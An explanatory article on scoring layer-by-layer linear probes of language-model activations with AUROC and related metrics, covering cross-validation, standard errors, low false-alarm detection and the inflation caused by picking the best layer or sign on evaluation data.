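# Scoring linear probes across transformer layers with AUROC, and the bias from picking the best layer on the evaluation data

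## How a concept is probed one layer at a time

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while turning input text into output text. The concept might be that a statement is false, that a user has harmful intent, or that an answer is a hallucination (fluent but unsupported by fact). The probe is called linear because it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A large model computes its activations in a few dozen successive layers. Researchers don't know beforehand which layer will work best for a given concept, so they usually train a separate probe at every layer and compare them. Most use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative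 one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced and named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Working with image classification networks, they fitted a linear classifier at each layer to predict the image's class from that layer's output, without changing the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error rate fell almost monotonically from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. The probes predicted the same classes the network had learned to output, so it is not very surprising that the last layers did best, and choosing a layer was not much of a problem.

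Work on language models uses the same method with different labels. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to flag conversations that might lead to significant harm. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, probed for corrupted context, meaning an error planted in an earlier step of an arithmetic problem the model is still solving. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, probed for hallucinated answers. The models were not built to output any of these concepts, and the last layer need not be the best place to look for them, so researchers have to choose a layer. In two of Aiersilan's three models, the best layer for ordinary-language benchmarks was between the 13th and the 18th of 32.

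### Layers, and the vector a probe works on

The transformer is, in the words of Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, "the standard architecture for building large language models". It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, that vector has 4,096 numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every position in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as

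$$x_i^{\text{mid},\,l} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \text{Attn}^l\big(X_{\le i}^{\,l-1}\big), \qquad x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\text{mid},\,l} + \text{FFN}^l\big(x_i^{\text{mid},\,l}\big),$$

where $i$ is the token's position and $l$ the layer's number. The first step, attention, takes a weighted mix of information from the vectors at positions up to and including $i$. The second, a feed-forward network, works on the vector at position $i$ alone. Both steps add their result to what was there before instead of replacing it. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel: at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The activation of a token at layer $l$ is the state of this stream after that layer, the vector $x_i^{\,l}$.

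The activation after layer 15 is the activation after layer 14 plus one update. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer writes into the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. Probes at neighbouring layers therefore receive much of the same information, and one would expect their scores to rise and fall together. This fits the smooth variation with depth that Aiersilan reports.

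Attention is also the only way information from one token can reach another token's vector. Goel and colleagues demonstrated this by including "layer 0", the raw embedding before any layer has run, among the layers they probed. At the last token of the prompt, the layer 0 probe's AUROC was exactly 0.500 in all five models, because the final token's embedding contains no information about an error planted earlier. One layer later, the AUROC was about 0.4 higher.

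A text of twelve tokens has twelve activations at each layer, and the probe needs one. The simplest way to get it is to keep the last token's activation and drop the rest, since attention has let that position draw on the whole text. The other common way is to average over the $T$ tokens:

$$a_{\text{last}}^{(l)} = x_T^{\,l}, \qquad a_{\text{mean}}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^{\,l}.$$

With a linear probe, the score of the average is the average of the per-token scores, so averaging gives every token an equal vote.

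Which token counts as "last" can affect the results. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran a model on a true and a false version of the same statement, then copied activations one at a time from one run into the other to see which ones shifted the model's output between "true" and "false". Activations over the statement's final word and its closing punctuation were among those that did. Marks and Tegmark chose the punctuation mark. When they tried the final word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that all the statements ending in "China" grouped together whether true or false. A single token may be too little for long conversations. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes did consistently poorly at detecting high stakes, and that averaging over tokens came close to the best of the six methods they tried. They think this is probably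 because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. No rule covers every concept, so Goel and colleagues tried both last-token and average pooling at every layer and kept the better one.

### A labelled dataset and two probes

A labelled concept dataset is a list of texts, each marked 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. Marks and Tegmark built several from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and, in 1,980 versions, "x is larger than y". Templates let truth vary from row to row while keeping most other things the same. Pairing texts serves the same purpose. Aiersilan paired a truthful answer with a hallucinated answer to the same question, and Goel and colleagues paired a clean copy of a problem with a corrupted one so that a probe could not score well just by recognising harder problems.

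This care is necessary because a probe will use anything that separates the two labels. The first high-stakes examples that McKenzie and colleagues obtained by prompting GPT-4o relied too heavily on particular words. They changed how they generated examples, then filtered out those that a classifier could label from tell-tale words alone. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. A probe trained only on those statements could be detecting likely text rather than truth. Partly for that reason, they added negated statements, for which the correlation is negative.

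Logistic regression is the commonest linear probe; *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes it as the usual baseline. For an activation $a$ with $d$ values it computes

$$z = b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\,\frac{a_j - m_j}{s_j}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $j$-th value over the training examples, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the label is 1. Training searches for the weights $w_j$ and the offset $b$ that make the known labels as probable as possible. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally good.

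The difference-of-means direction needs no search. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad \text{score}(a) = \theta^{\top} a .$$

If activations had only two values, with true statements averaging (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), then $\theta$ would be (2, 0). A new statement at (2.5, 4) would score 5 and one at (1.2, 4) would score 2.4, so the first would rank as more likely to be true. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so neither probe needs a well-chosen cut-off to get a good AUROC.

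Marks and Tegmark call the second method mass-mean probing, and argue that logistic regression can miss the direction that represents truth. Suppose that truth lies along one direction in the space of activations, and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the unrelated feature, which improves classification but moves the weights away from the truth direction. The difference of means stays along the truth direction because the unrelated feature averages out. Since the tilt helps to classify new data of the same kind as the training data, they also give a corrected score, $\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their own class's mean. This is Fisher's linear discriminant of 1936. In their experiments, mass-mean probes classified about as accurately as logistic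 regression, so either method suits someone who only wants a detector, but intervening along the mass-mean directions had more effect on the model's answers.

### Why the score must come from other examples

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, and a typical training set has a few hundred examples. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random, so the training score is not evidence that the layer encodes the concept. Alain and Bengio recommended reducing the number of features partly for this reason.

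So researchers divide the data into three sets. They fit the probe's weights on the training set and use the validation set to make the choices that fitting leaves open, such as how long to train or which layer to use. They hold back the test set until those choices are final, then compute the score on it. Aiersilan split each benchmark 70:10:20, so a benchmark with 400 items has 280 for training, 40 for validation and 80 for testing. To interpret a reported score, readers need to know which examples it was computed on, and these are called the evaluation data, whatever their name in the paper.

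A fixed split wastes data when the dataset is small, so researchers usually use *k*-fold cross-validation instead. With *k* = 5 and 1,000 statements, the researcher divides the statements into five folds of 200, trains a probe on four folds and scores it on the fifth. The researcher repeats this until each fold has been held out once, so that every statement gets a score from a probe that never trained on it, and then averages the five folds' scores.

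This guarantee is weaker when the statements resemble one another. If the clean copy of a problem is in the training folds and the corrupted copy is in the held-out fold, the probe has in effect been trained on the problem it is tested on. Goel and colleagues' ordinary folds had this weakness, but they also ran a second version that kept all copies of a problem in the same fold, and the probes still detected the corruption.

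Researchers can also use cross-validation to choose a layer. McKenzie and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation on their synthetic training data, picked layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and reported scores only from other datasets. They kept layer 31 even though a further cross-validation run ranked layer 30 first.

### One run from start to finish

For example, a researcher might have 1,000 statements, 500 true and 500 false, and a model with 32 layers and 4,096 values per activation. The researcher runs the model once on each statement and saves the last token's activation after every layer. This gives 32 vectors per statement, or about 131 million numbers in all. The researcher then randomly assigns 700 statements to training, 100 to validation and 200 to testing, keeping each set half true and half false, and uses the same split for every layer.

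The researcher then fits a separate logistic regression probe to the 700 training activations from each of the 32 layers. Fitting takes little compute once the activations are saved, so probing every layer is practical. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in code, describes probing after each layer as typical. Each probe scores the 200 test statements, and its scores yield one AUROC. The layer curve plots these 32 values against layer number.

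Real curves often rise through the early layers and peak later. On TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark whose wrong answers mimic plausible human errors, Aiersilan's linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored highest at layer 13, at 0.914. The top of a curve can also be flat. On a set of simple synthetic statements, the small nonlinear probes trained for comparison reached 1.000 at several late layers, and Aiersilan calls the choice among those layers arbitrary.

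The researcher now has 32 candidate results, but an abstract usually reports only one. The number of candidates is often higher. Aiersilan included the raw embedding as layer 0 and tested three models on four benchmarks, which gives 380 combinations of model, benchmark and layer for the linear probe. The paper's main table reports the best layer's score for each of the twelve pairs of model and benchmark, and the abstract gives the range of those scores, 0.904 to 1.000. For Llama-3.1-8B, Goel and colleagues had 33 layers and two pooling methods, which gives 66 candidates, and the best scored 0.997. Readers need to know how many candidates such a score was chosen from and which examples were used to choose it, because picking the best layer on the evaluation data tends to inflate its score.

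## What AUROC measures, and what it leaves out

A probe gives each example a score and flags the examples that score above a chosen cut-off. At a given cut-off, the detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of positive examples flagged, and the false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of negative examples flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every possible cut-off. It starts at (0, 0), where the cut-off is so high that the probe flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where the probe flags everything. AUROC is the area under this curve.

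### Why the area is a probability

Suppose a probe gives three positive examples the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four negative examples the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. As the cut-off falls, the ROC curve steps up by 1/3 at each positive example and right by 1/4 at each negative one. In order, the steps are up, right, up, up, right, right, right. The first step right is at a height of 1/3, so the area beneath it is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The other three are at a height of 1 and have a combined area of 9/12 beneath them. The AUROC is the total area, 10/12, or about 0.833.

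Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a positive example with a negative one. The positive at 0.9 beats all four negatives, and the positives at 0.6 and 0.4 beat three each, which makes 10 of 12. The two calculations agree because every negative example contributes one strip, and the height of that strip is the share of positives that score above it. Adding up the strips therefore averages over all the pairs:

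$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0} S(s_i^{+}, s_j^{-}), \qquad S = \begin{cases} 1 & s_i^{+} > s_j^{-}\\ \tfrac12 & s_i^{+} = s_j^{-}\\ 0 & s_i^{+} < s_j^{-}\end{cases}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples, and $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ are their scores. A tie between a positive and a negative example counts as one half because the ROC curve then moves up and right at once, along the diagonal of a rectangle, and half of the rectangle's area lies under that diagonal.

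Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, brought this equivalence to radiologists, crediting earlier work by Green and Swets and by Bamber. In their example, one reader rated CT scans from 51 patients with a disease and 58 without on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Using only five ratings produced many ties, but the average over all 2,958 pairs was 0.893, exactly the area under the curve drawn with straight lines between its points. This average is also the Wilcoxon (or Mann-Whitney) statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. The equivalence holds for any shape of the two score distributions.

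### Why it suits a comparison of layers

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the examples, so a researcher comparing 32 probes does not have to choose a cut-off for each one, and a poorly chosen cut-off cannot make a layer seem to lack information. The scale of the scores does not affect AUROC either. This helps because a difference-of-means probe's scores depend on the size of the activations, which varies from layer to layer.

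Class proportions do not affect AUROC either. If the evaluation data contained ten copies of each negative example above, the positive example would score higher in 100 of 120 pairs, and AUROC would still be 0.833. A researcher can therefore evaluate a probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and expect a similar AUROC on data where harmful prompts are rare, provided that each class contains the same kinds of prompts in both datasets.

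An uninformative probe has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at every layer, whatever the mix of classes. Goel and colleagues found exactly 0.500 at layer 0 with last-token pooling, probably because the probe had no information to use there. If every prompt ends in the same token, every raw embedding at that position is identical, so the probe gives every prompt the same score and every pair is a tie.

Because AUROC does not depend on the scale of a probe's scores, a probe can have a perfect AUROC even if its outputs are unusable as probabilities. For example, a probe that scores every negative example at 0.98 and every positive one at 0.99 has an AUROC of 1. AUROC also does not indicate where to put the cut-off.

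### Accuracy and average precision

Accuracy, the share of examples that a classifier labels correctly, depends on both the cut-off and the class proportions. The probe in the example above gets five of its seven examples right with a cut-off of 0.5 and six right with a cut-off of 0.35, although its scores are the same. If one example in 1,000 is positive, a classifier that labels every example negative is 99.9% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. A dip in accuracy at one layer could mean that the concept is harder to read there, or only that the cut-off was poorly suited to that layer's scores.

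Average precision is a more serious alternative to AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are positive. Average precision is the mean of the precision values recorded at each positive example while moving down the ranking from the highest score. In the example, the positives rank first, third and fourth, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their average is 0.806. Average precision approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC (recall is another name for the detection rate), and many papers use "average precision" and "AUPRC" interchangeably.

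Unlike AUROC, average precision changes with the class proportions. With ten copies of each negative example, the precisions become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, and the average falls to 0.466. The chance level also changes, because a random ranking has an average precision of about the share of positives. *KIGNet* (2025), a paper on classifying sprays of particles in physics, has ten equally common classes and so puts the random baseline at about 0.1.

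Many researchers think this makes average precision the better measure when positives are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classification with very unequal classes, cites a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier for the usual argument that abundant negative examples can dominate AUROC, so a large improvement in finding the rare class may barely change it. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) chose the probe with the highest AUPRC on the validation set for testing, because many abnormalities are rare.

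McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason to switch. They wrote both measures in terms of the false-alarm rate that results from setting the cut-off $t$ at the score of a randomly drawn positive example:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(y=0)\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right].$$

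Apart from the fixed factor $P(y=0)$, the share of negatives, AUPRC differs from AUROC only in dividing by $P(\text{score} > t)$, the share of all examples that the probe flags at cut-off $t$. This share is small at high cut-offs, so AUPRC gives the most weight to false alarms among the highest scores, while AUROC weights all false alarms equally.

In the seven-example probe, one negative scores 0.7 and ranks above two positives. Moving it down one place raises AUROC from 10/12 to 11/12 and average precision from 0.806 to 0.917. Moving it down another place raises both to 1. AUROC gains 0.083 each time, while average precision gains 0.111 from the first correction, which is nearer the top of the ranking, and 0.083 from the second. McDermott and colleagues proved that correcting any wrongly ordered neighbouring pair adds the same amount to AUROC, but adds more to AUPRC the higher the pair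 ranks. Their proof doesn't depend on class proportions. They argue that the choice of metric should depend on how people will use the scores. They recommend AUROC for comparing models when no particular use is in view, or when missing a positive is the more serious mistake. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are the more serious mistake and only the top of the ranking matters, as in picking a few candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

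They also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better when classes are unequal in size, and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 135 of the rest cited only papers that do not make the claim. This explains how the claim became so common without much scrutiny, but does not show that it is false.

AUPRC can also favor some sources over others when the evaluation data are pooled. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, and repeatedly made whichever change most improved the chosen measure. Optimizing AUPRC mainly improved the ranking in the group with the higher share of positives, and in one version of the experiment the other group's ranking got worse. Optimizing AUROC improved both groups together. On real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups' shares of positives were close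 and clearer where they differed more. A researcher who picks a layer by average precision on pooled prompt collections might likewise get the layer that works best on the collection with the highest share of positives.

A better objection than the one about rarity is that AUROC is often high even when most of a detector's alarms would be false. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide for medical researchers, answers that AUPRC is usually lower under these conditions because it measures something else, and that this does not make AUROC an overestimate. That is correct, but a reader who sees only AUROC still learns nothing about false alarms in practice. Reporting AUPRC only partly solves this problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, points out that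 neither AUROC nor AUPRC by itself reflects the burden of false alarms. AUROC is the sensible default for a layer curve, which compares layers with no particular use in mind, but neither measure is enough for a probe that will monitor real traffic.

### Hand's objection

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, begins a more radical criticism of AUROC with a familiar weakness. If two ROC curves cross, the classifier with the larger area may be worse over the range of cut-offs that anybody would use. Suppose one probe's curve jumps straight to a detection rate of 0.6 with no false alarms, then rises in a straight line to (1, 1), giving an area of 0.80. A second probe's curve rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.95), then in another to (1, 1), giving an area of about 0.88. The second probe has the higher AUROC, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it detects about 5% of positives,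 while the first detects 60%. Hand argues that crossing is especially likely between classifiers of similar quality, as probes at neighbouring layers usually are.

Hand's main objection to AUROC is that it weighs the two kinds of error differently for different classifiers. For any ratio between the harm of a missed positive and the harm of a false alarm, some cut-off minimizes the total loss. If nobody knows the ratio in advance, it makes sense to average this minimum loss over a range of plausible ratios. Hand showed that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, but that the weights on the ratios come from the classifier's own distribution of scores. Comparing two layers by AUROC could then amount to treating a missed harmful prompt as ten times as bad as a false alarm at one layer and twenty times as bad at the next. The relative harm of the errors depends on the problem and should not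 change with the probe. Hand proposed an alternative, the H measure, which applies the same weights to every classifier.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the trouble comes from assuming that people always choose the best possible cut-off. They dropped that assumption. In their version, the cut-off is the score of an example drawn at random from the data, and every cost ratio is equally likely, whichever classifier is under test. If the two classes are weighted equally, the expected loss is

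$$\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2} + \frac14,$$

so a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss. They also note that Hand's criticism never applied to the probability that a positive example outranks a negative one, which has the same meaning for every classifier.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, replied that the problem does not depend on costs. Even if scores are true probabilities and the aim is to average the share of correct classifications over plausible cut-offs, AUROC implies a different distribution of cut-offs for each classifier. They found that AUROC is coherent for screening, where there are only enough resources to examine a fixed share of cases, so the cut-off has to depend on the other cases' scores. Even then, AUROC gives equal weight to examining 1% of cases and examining 90%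 of them, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate.

The dispute is mostly about whether AUROC measures the quality of decisions, and Hand has the stronger argument there, because choosing a cut-off by picking a random example is a strange way to run a detector. But a layer curve only needs AUROC to be the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which Hand lists among its natural interpretations. If layer 14 has a higher AUROC than layer 13, its probe ranks such pairs correctly more often, but it would not necessarily make the better monitor.

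### How far the score varies by chance

Another sample of examples would give a somewhat different AUROC. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error, the typical size of this variation, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0}},$$

where $A$ is the AUROC, $Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both outrank one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive outranks two random negatives. The extra terms are necessary because the pairs are not independent. One oddly worded positive example takes part in $n_0$ pairs and can lose them all. Hanley and McNeil estimated $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the CT ratings and got a standard error of 0.032 for the AUROC of 0.893. A common shortcut avoids that step by setting $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$; the manual of GraphPad, a statistics program, gives the approximation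 for $Q_2$.

If the probe has found no signal, then $A = 1/2$. Both $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are 1/3, because any one of three random scores is equally likely to be the lowest, or the highest. The formula then simplifies to

$$\text{SE}_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}.$$

With 50 positive and 50 negative examples this is 0.058, and with 500 of each it is 0.018. The table gives the values for stronger probes, calculated with the shortcut for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$.

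| Positives and negatives | AUROC 0.5 | AUROC 0.9 | AUROC 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

A probe with no signal, evaluated on 50 examples of each class, will have an AUROC above 0.6 about one time in 25. Class proportions do not change the expected AUROC, but they do affect its precision, which is limited by the size of the smaller class. With 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, the no-signal standard error is 0.092, and adding more negatives would hardly reduce it.

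The formula also assumes that the examples are independent and that the probe is fixed. Near-copies of the same problem provide less information than the same number of independent examples, and retraining the probe on other examples would add further variation.

Comparing two layers calls for a different calculation, because both probes score the same examples. A statement that is hard for the probe at layer 13 is usually hard for the probe at layer 14 too, so a difficult sample lowers both AUROCs, and the difference between them varies less than either AUROC does. According to *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a page in the manual for the statistics program MedCalc, ignoring this makes the standard error of the difference too large and real differences harder to detect.

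The usual solution comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. For each positive example, one computes $a_i$, the share of negatives that it outranks. For each negative, one computes $b_j$, the share of positives that outrank it. In the seven-example case, the $a_i$ are 1, 3/4 and 3/4, and the $b_j$ are 1/3, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets average 0.833, the AUROC. To compare two probes, one takes the difference in $a_i$ and in $b_j$ between them, example by example, and computes

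$$z = \frac{\text{AUROC}_1 - \text{AUROC}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\text{var}(\Delta a)}{n_1} + \dfrac{\text{var}(\Delta b)}{n_0}}}.$$

Values of $z$ beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely if the two probes are equally good.

The pairing can make a large difference. Suppose two probes have AUROCs near 0.9 on 100 positives and 100 negatives, each with a standard error of 0.023. If their errors were uncorrelated, the difference would have a standard error of 0.032, and a gap of 0.03 would be weak evidence that the probes differ. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would be 0.010, and the same gap would be about three standard errors. The test is valid for two layers that the researcher named in advance, but not for a layer chosen because it scored highest on the same examples.

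### Detection when false alarms must be rare

A monitor that reads millions of conversations has to work at the far left of the ROC curve, where false alarms are few. A simple model shows how little of that region a good AUROC guarantees. Assume that positive and negative scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their means are $d$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is then normal with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$. This gives

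$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \text{detection at 1\% false alarms} = \Phi(d - 2.33),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations above the negative mean that leaves 1% of negatives above the cut-off. An AUROC of 0.98 requires $d = 2.90$, and the detection rate is about 72%. For an AUROC of 0.95 it is 50%, and for 0.90 it is 30%.

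Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. If one conversation in 1,000 is positive, the probe with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 72 of the 100 positives in 100,000 conversations and also flags 999 harmless ones, so about 7% of its alarms are right. Changing the share of positives changes this percentage but not AUROC. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) therefore prefers a criterion that limits the share of alarms that are false and measures how many positives the detector can still find within that limit.

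Real scores need not be normally distributed, so measurements are better than the normal model. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports both kinds of score for probes that detect harmful requests. The 12 models have between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters and come from four families, each with a base version, an instruction-tuned version and an "abliterated" version, whose mechanism for refusing has been removed. Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chose the layer on a separate 50 of each, and evaluated on 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts. One method uses the difference of means, another, Soft-AUC, adjusts the direction to maximise a smooth version of the pair count, and a third uses the angle between an activation and a fitted direction. The study also ran four existing safety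 classifiers on the same prompts.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-AUC direction, mean of 12 models | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Difference of means, mean of 12 models | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Angle-based direction, mean of 12 models | 0.962 | 0.607 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 0.304 |

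(The paper's list of contributions attributes the 0.982 to the difference of means, but its results and its model-by-model figures show that it belongs to Soft-AUC.)

The Soft-AUC and difference-of-means directions differ by 0.007 in AUROC and by 0.091 in detection rate. From ShieldGemma's AUROC, the normal model predicts a detection rate of about 45%, but the measured rate was 30%. Soft-AUC detected 80%, above the predicted rate of about 74%. The relation between AUROC and detection rate therefore depends on the detector, so one can't be reliably converted into the other.

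The gap was largest when Llorente-Saguer applied a direction from one version of a model to another. Using the direction from the base version of Gemma-3 on the instruction-tuned version lowered AUROC by 0.057, to 0.922, which would still be a good score in many papers. But detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 0.751 to 0.175.

High scores on both measures can still have a trivial cause. Before any probing, Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in one collection all ended in a full stop, while most of the benign ones did not. A classifier using only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation from every prompt.

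A detection rate at 1% false alarms is noisy because, with 750 benign prompts, only seven or eight of them determine the cut-off. For the abliterated version of Qwen2.5, the Soft-AUC direction had an AUROC of 0.981, with a 95% interval from 0.975 to 0.986. Its detection rate was 0.718, with an interval from 0.455 to 0.840. In an evaluation set with 100 negatives, the top 1% is a single example, which is too few for a useful estimate. Researchers sometimes compromise by computing the area under only the low-false-alarm part of the curve. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a practical review for radiologists, describes this partial area alongside the detection rate at a chosen point. Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting AUROC together with at least one detection rate, at the lowest false-alarm rate that the number of benign examples can support. That seems right, because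 AUROC is steadier for comparing layers and the detection rate is closer to what a user of the monitor would experience.

### Scores below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means negative examples tend to outrank positive ones. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$, so an AUROC of 0.3 is as informative as one of 0.7 if the direction is known in advance.

Many AUROCs below 0.5 arise by chance, since a probe with no signal scores below 0.5 about half the time. Others are real reversals. Goel and colleagues compared their probes with signals computed from the model's output, including entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. They set the sign of each signal beforehand so that a higher value should indicate an error. For Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, entropy had an AUROC of 0.308 because the model was less uncertain when its context contained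 an error. Flipping the sign afterwards would have given 0.692 and hidden this reversal.

Using the evaluation labels to decide whether to flip a probe's sign also raises the score. A researcher who reverses the sign whenever the AUROC $A$ is below 0.5 reports the larger of $A$ and $1-A$, which means choosing between two candidate probes on the same data used to score them. The reported score can never be below 0.5, and if there is no signal, it exceeds 0.5 by about 0.8 standard errors on average. With 50 examples of each class, a useless probe scores 0.546 on average. Picking the best of many layers on the evaluation data inflates the score in the same way, but by more.

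For directions fitted without harmful examples, Llorente-Saguer reports an "effective AUROC", which is the larger of $A$ and $1-A$ on the evaluation set. One of these baselines is a random direction, which is as likely to point one way as the other, so its expected $A$ is 0.5. The effective AUROC of the random directions ranged from 0.54 to 0.74 across the 12 models, with a mean of 0.64.

With 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts, sampling error accounts for only about 0.01 of that excess. The rest must come from broad differences between the two sets of prompts, which almost any direction picks up to some extent. Whether a random direction scores above or below 0.5 is a matter of chance, but the sign correction flips the scores below 0.5 so that they all count as successful separation. The other sign-corrected baselines, which score below 0.78 in the paper, therefore have to exceed roughly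 0.64 to do better than a random direction.

The confidence intervals have the same defect. A sign-free score cannot go below 0.5, so an interval built from such scores will lie above 0.5 even when there is no signal. Several of the weakest baselines have intervals that start at 0.501, but this does not show that they perform better than chance.

None of this affects the study's main figures. The Soft-AUC and difference-of-means directions get their sign from the training prompts, where the researcher knows which examples are harmful, and any probe with labelled training data can do the same. A score without training data can take its sign from its meaning, as Goel and colleagues' signals did. In both cases, the evaluation AUROC must be allowed to fall below 0.5.

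## What a layer's AUROC shows about the model

Suppose a probe at layer 14 detects false statements with an AUROC of 0.95 on examples that weren't used to fit the probe or choose the layer. This directly supports only the claim that falsehood is linearly decodable at layer 14, meaning that a weighted sum of the layer's activation values tends to rank false statements above true ones in data like the evaluation data. Readers might also conclude that the model represents falsehood there, or that it uses this information to produce its output, but those are separate claims that the AUROC doesn't directly support.

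### Decodable, represented and used

A probe can decode a label from a layer that doesn't represent the concept, because it may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept in the dataset. For example, Llorente-Saguer's harmful prompts ended with full stops, which a probe could detect instead of harm. Claiming that a model represents harm requires at least some evidence that its activations vary with harm when the punctuation, wording and format stay the same.

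Some philosophers require more before they say a model represents a concept. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, including that the system uses the information to perform a task and that it can misrepresent. The paper drops the misrepresentation requirement and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about it less general. If use is part of the definition, no AUROC can establish that a model represents a concept. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains why. Researchers fit the probe after training the model, so the probe's score measures a correlation between activations and labels and doesn't take the model's own predictions into account.

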